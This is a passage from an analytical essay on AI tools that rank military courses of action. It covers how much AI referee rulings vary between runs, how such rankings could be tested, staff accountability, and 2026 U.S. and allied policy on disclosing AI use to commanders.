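*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) measured the same thing with AI referees in a non-combat exercise about a cyber incident. The referees ruled on 378 player actions, and each action succeeded or failed on a fixed roll of a 20-sided die, so only a change in the ruling could change the outcome. When a referee started from a difficulty set by the rules and could adjust it, a second run changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When the referee set the difficulty freely, a second run changed 14% to 16%. Replacing Opus 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro changed outcomes about three percentage points more often than a second run did, but nine games were too few to confirm the difference.

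The instructions designers give a model for judging COAs may therefore affect the stability of its rankings more than which of two leading models they buy. A ranking tied to the commander's criteria and to simulated losses should vary less than one from a model told only to pick the best COA. The more stable ranking may still be wrong every time. Epstein measured how much rulings varied but had no way to know which were correct.

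### Scoring a COA after the operation

The outcome of an operation does not show which COA was best, because the commander can carry out only one. If the brigade captures the town by the river road, nobody learns how an attack over the high ground would have gone, and the river road attack may have succeeded only because the defenders' radios failed.

The staff can still compare the result with the forecast for the COA that the brigade carried out. If the software predicted five to eight hours and the advance took eleven, the staff has evidence that its estimates of movement time are too low. Over many operations or field exercises, these comparisons could show whether the numbers behind a ranking are sound, but only for the COAs that commanders selected.

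That selection distorts the comparison. Suppose two COAs would each lose 30 vehicles, and the software's forecast for each is independently 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal chance. The COA with the lower forecast ranks first, and its forecast averages 25 vehicles because the software is more likely to have underestimated its losses. Actual losses will then exceed the forecast by five on average, even though the software's forecasts as a whole have no bias.

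Simulation can test every course of action (COA) against the same enemy, which a real operation cannot do. The South Korean design in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* relies on this to pick the best COA. Separating two close COAs, such as one that wins 55% of its battles and one that wins 50%, takes about 1,600 simulated battles for each. That is easy for fast software but infeasible for a staff wargaming by hand.

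If the tool ranks courses of action by simulated results, testing it in the same simulation proves very little. The tool would score almost perfectly however badly the simulation modelled mud or jamming. A fair test needs a second simulation built on different assumptions, and enemies that react to the plan.

Wargames with human players provide a thinking enemy but far fewer runs. Their results also depend on who decides the outcome of each move. Suppose a COA's success depends on six rulings by an AI referee, and each has an independent 15% chance of changing on a second run. The chance that at least one changes is 62%, or 26% if the chance per ruling is 5%. Overall success rates can hide these changes. In Epstein's exercise, a panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes under the rulebook, but the number of successes rose by only eight. Two referees could therefore agree on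 how often plans succeed and still disagree about which plan should rank first.

Testers could check a tool's ranking with less effort by planting a flaw in a sound COA, so that the right answer is known. Following the method of Ebadian and colleagues, they could route the COA's supplies over a bridge that an intelligence report lists as destroyed, then see whether the tool ranks the original higher. New scenarios would be safer than famous battles, which are probably in a language model's training data. Failing such a test would be a good reason to hide a tool's ranking. Passing it would show that the tool can detect mistakes, but not that it can weigh a fast COA against one that protects the force.

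Testers can compare the tool's ranking with the judgement of several experienced planners, which is the nearest thing to a correct answer. The planners should rank the same COAs separately, using the commander's written priorities and without seeing the tool's ranking. Where most of them agree, testers can count how often the tool's choice matches theirs. Where they split, the test should accept any COA with substantial support, since marking the tool wrong when its choice matches that of half the experts would understate its accuracy. Ohlund wants future DASH experiments to include more problems with "no perfect answer". For those problems, a single accuracy figure for the tool's first choice would mean little unless the Air Force also published the priorities behind it.

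## Who answers for a recommendation that began with an AI tool

However accurate a tool's ranking is, officers have to present it to the commander as their own advice. When an operations officer says "we recommend the river road", the commander can reasonably assume that the staff has examined this course of action and will stand behind it. If the staff took the idea from software without much thought, that assumption is wrong, but the commander can't tell from the wording.

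### What a recommendation carries

A staff recommendation can include a prediction that a course of action will work, a judgement that its risks are acceptable, and a named person's responsibility for both. For example, the staff might predict that the brigade will reach the town by the river road in five to eight hours and lose 15 to 35 vehicles. Advising the commander to accept those losses in order to arrive sooner is a judgement about risk. Because an officer presents the advice, the commander knows whom to question, and whom to hold responsible if nobody checked the bridge.

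A tool can predict outcomes and help assess risk. For example, it can estimate the chance of losing more than 30 vehicles and flag any COA that exceeds a limit the commander has set. Only the commander can set that limit. Without it, a language model can still write "this risk is acceptable", but that statement is a guess.

Responsibility has to come from a person. Canter (2026), a Pentagon strategic planner, writes in *Automating the Action Officer* that AI tools "are fundamentally not responsible entities". Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, separates accountability from traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output. A good log can show what the software calculated and which options it rejected, but somebody still has to answer for acting on the result. Filler thinks such logs could make it easier to hold commanders to account,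 because it has always been hard to see how people make decisions under stress.

The commander answers for the decision, no matter who gave the advice. Filler compares the commander to a Navy captain who loses her command after a negligent collision, even though she was asleep in her cabin. But the staff is still responsible for its advice. Under the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), users are not inherently responsible for what a tool generates, but they are responsible for the products and decisions they make with its help. By that rule, a staff that recommends a tool's COA is responsible for that recommendation.

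The commander is therefore owed officers who have compared the COAs, can explain their choice and will defend it under questioning. The idea needn't be original, since staffs have always borrowed plans from manuals, earlier operations and bright captains. Canter warns that too much automated analysis produces a staff that can't explain how it reached a conclusion beyond pasting in the model's text. Such a staff adds no judgement of its own to the model's prediction.

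### The same words at two decision briefings

Two hypothetical brigades have the same mission but different planning tools. 1st Brigade's tool scores three COAs and ranks River first, Ridge second and Split third. The officers read the ranking, run a short wargame, find no reason to disagree and adopt River. 2nd Brigade's tool lists the same COAs without ranking them, but River comes first, with the longest description and no caveats. The officers read this as a recommendation of River, as readers of an uneven list may well do. They run the same short wargame and adopt River too.

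At both decision briefings, the staff presents all three COAs with their advantages and disadvantages, and the operations officer says, "We recommend River." Neither commander can tell from this how much the software contributed.

Suppose each commander asks what the software recommended. 1st Brigade's officer can show the ranking, and the commander can ask about the scores and weights behind it. 2nd Brigade's officer can truthfully answer that the software made no recommendation. That commander may then treat the staff's choice as independent of the software, though it is no more independent than 1st Brigade's. The officer may not realize this, because people often fail to notice that wording has steered them.

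The records differ in the same way. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025) tells system owners to keep prompts and AI-generated content as official records, and to manage successive versions and feedback. Under that rule, 1st Brigade's records would contain a ranking that matches the staff's recommendation. The staff might have chosen River anyway, so the match wouldn't prove that the ranking swayed anyone, but an investigator could start there. 2nd Brigade's records would contain three COAs and no stated preference. An investigator might notice that River came first and had the most text, but couldn't tell whether the officers had read this as advice.

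Annett and Giordano's *Losing the Loop* says that human judgement remains "active, visible, and attributable" as long as AI serves as an analytic tool. 2nd Brigade's recommendation is attributable because a named officer gave it, but the brigade's commander can't see how much human judgement went into it.

Agreement among the officers can also mislead a commander. Suppose the choice is between two COAs that are equally likely to be the better one, and each of five section heads, working alone, picks the better one 60% of the time. If all five independently choose River, the chance that River is better is:

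0.6<sup>5</sup> / (0.6<sup>5</sup> + 0.4<sup>5</sup>) = 0.88

If all five took their choice from one tool that is right 60% of the time, the chance that they are right is still 60%. The commander sees five officers agree but has only one opinion. Real section heads are never fully independent, because they share the same orders, manuals and guidance, so 88% would be too high even in a headquarters without AI. A shared tool makes them less independent. In 1st Brigade, the commander can at least discover the common source by asking to see the ranking, but in 2nd Brigade each officer may sincerely believe that the choice was their own.

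### What the rules required in 2026

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), covers neither brigade's tool. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it covers only weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or presents commanders with ranked COAs. By the same reasoning, it leaves out software that presents unranked ones.

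Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the gap is dangerous because these tools shape a decision before any person considers it. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive and to make one named person in the chain of command accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. They also call for legal reviews, for operators to review every AI-generated target, and for the military to keep logs and readable traces of the software's reasoning.

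Naming an accountable officer helps only if that officer can check the output. Filler discusses the fear that commanders will become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" as software moves from supporting decisions to making them. An operations officer with ten minutes to approve a ranking of courses of action would be in much the same position. Reasoning traces are of limited help, because the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its ranking.

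CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes regulating, as a weapon system in its own right, the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would cover targeting tools, but perhaps not a tool that only compares two routes to a town.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* noted in early September that the time was nearly up. A revision could bring planning tools within its scope, but the memorandum doesn't specifically ask for this. The memorandum makes commanders accountable for using AI lawfully and protecting civil liberties, but its unclassified text has no rule on what a staff must tell a commander about AI. It also orders a separate policy on AI in national security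 systems, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex. Either could add such a rule.

*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate language would reach final passage. Records of target selection would not necessarily show how a staff came to prefer one COA.

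The Army's 2024 guidance, which applies until the Army replaces it, comes closest to requiring disclosure. Users "should label" any document they create wholly or partly with generative AI, and should use their judgement about whether to add a citation. But 1st Brigade's commander could not learn from a "produced with AI" label that the tool had ranked River first. The guidance also covers only generative AI, meaning models that create new content, so software that only scores the staff's own COAs in a simulation may fall outside it.

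The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5400.19* (2025) governs AI in public affairs, which does not include briefings to a commander. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that under the instruction, visuals made or edited with generative AI for public affairs should cite its use. Two military schools have rules for written work, but these do not bind a headquarters in the field. The Naval Postgraduate School uses a statement of which AI tool the writer used, why and how, according to Air University's *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*. Marine Corps University prohibits using AI content in place of a person's own foundational analysis.

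British and NATO policy also puts responsibility on people. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, cites the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and the NATO principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply". A staff could meet both standards without telling the commander what its software had proposed, although more detailed British or NATO instructions may require more.

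Any new Pentagon-wide rule would be hard to enforce. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

### Should AI shrink the staff?

If software produces more of the analysis, a headquarters may need fewer people. Richards and Arrington argue that AI should shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for it. They envision a smaller staff with more expertise per officer. Such a staff could disperse more easily and would emit fewer radio and other electronic signals for an enemy to detect.

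Some results suggest that AI tools can greatly reduce staff labor. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003 with only 20. In an experiment closer to planning, at the Command and General Staff College, Weist and Kepley's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared a staff of 14 students with two students who built and used a set of AI agents. The full staff took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 person-hours against 4.

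However, Weist and Kepley rated the AI-assisted briefing as 60% equivalent to the staff's, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. It also lacked risk assessments and some other elements because the agents' instructions had gaps. The agents ran on models of about the GPT-4.1 generation, and newer ones would probably draw better maps. Better instructions could also have produced a list of risks, but the students would still have had to judge which risks the commander should accept, and two people have less knowledge to draw on for this than fourteen.

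Richards and Arrington acknowledge that cutting too many people would make a headquarters fragile. A small staff may not be able to keep working if it loses its network or a section chief during a crisis, as a large one can. They propose that the Pentagon designate one headquarters as a testbed before it goes further. The testbed idea partly answers a warning in a War on the Rocks article against reorganising the armed forces around AI without extraordinary confidence in its reliability in wartime.

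Critics also fear that officers will lose the expertise they need to judge a recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeated deference to AI may erode people's ability to make complex assessments themselves. Weist and Kepley report a similar worry about junior officers who hand over to AI their running estimates, the assessments that each staff section continually updates. They add that a smoothly written AI product can conceal conflicts between priorities that a human staff would have brought out by arguing. They reply that AI frees officers from routine work to concentrate on framing the problem and on ethical judgement. This is possible, but an experiment on a single mission analysis couldn't show whether officers' skills improve or decline over several years.

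The running estimate is the main difficulty for the proposal to shrink staffs. Richards and Arrington would look there first for ways to use AI, but they also say a section uses the estimate to turn raw information into judgement, so it belongs partly to the half of the headquarters they want to keep. A logistics officer who builds a fuel estimate by hand learns that it depends on one bridge and on trucks that keep breaking down. An officer who receives the finished estimate may not know which assumption to question when the tool ranks River first.

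A testbed could examine this if it measured more than speed. Every few months, trainers could switch off the AI, ask the staff to find a serious flaw in a course of action, and compare the results with those of a conventional staff. The trial would have to run until the officers who learned the work without AI had moved on, because a headquarters can rely on their experience for years. The Senate committee's draft bill would also have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential warfighting skills.

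### Telling the commander what the tool proposed

One simple remedy needs no reorganisation. At the decision briefing, the staff would state what the tool proposed, in what order, and where the staff departed from it. In 2nd Brigade, the operations officer might say:

> The software drafted eight COAs and removed five that failed your screening criteria. It listed the other three in the order River, Ridge, Split and did not rank them. We read its list before comparing the COAs ourselves. After the wargame, we raised River's expected losses and changed its supply plan. We recommend River because you told us speed matters most.

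This statement takes about half a minute and gives the commander several things to ask about, such as the five discarded COAs or whether any officer preferred Ridge before reading the list. Doctrine already calls for staffs to report significant disagreement among officers but not disagreement with their software, which a statement like this one would cover.

Over time, the statements would also show how often a staff departs from its tool's ranking. If 1st Brigade adopted the tool's first choice in all of 20 exercises, the tool might be excellent, or the officers might be accepting its ranking without checking it. Trainers could find out by planting a flaw in the top-ranked course of action in the next exercise.

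One drawback of the remedy is that a commander who hears that the software ranked River first may give River extra weight. The staff can reduce this risk by presenting its own comparison before the tool's ranking. Officers may also make token changes to look independent, or repeat a stock sentence at every briefing. If commanders treat the use of AI as a sign of laziness, staffs may conceal it or give up useful tools. Filler argues that refusing to use AI can itself be a moral failure when AI could reasonably have reduced civilian harm or protected friendly forces.

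A statement that covers only the COAs would also leave out any influence the tool had earlier. In Weist and Kepley's experiment, one of the agents proposed the evaluation criteria for comparing COAs. If a tool suggests speed as a criterion and the commander approves it, that criterion favors River before anyone has drafted it. The staff should disclose any criteria or weights that came from software, ideally when the commander approves them at the mission analysis briefing.

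Disclosure works better for 1st Brigade than for 2nd Brigade. 1st Brigade's staff can easily report the tool's declared ranking and where they departed from it. 2nd Brigade's staff can report the order of the tool's unranked list, but officers can't disclose a preference they absorbed without noticing. 2nd Brigade could attach the tool's original text so the chief of staff can check it for slanted wording, and could have officers record their own preferences before they read the list. Supporters of open rankings can fairly point out that 1st Brigade gets most of the same benefit by showing the commander one screen.
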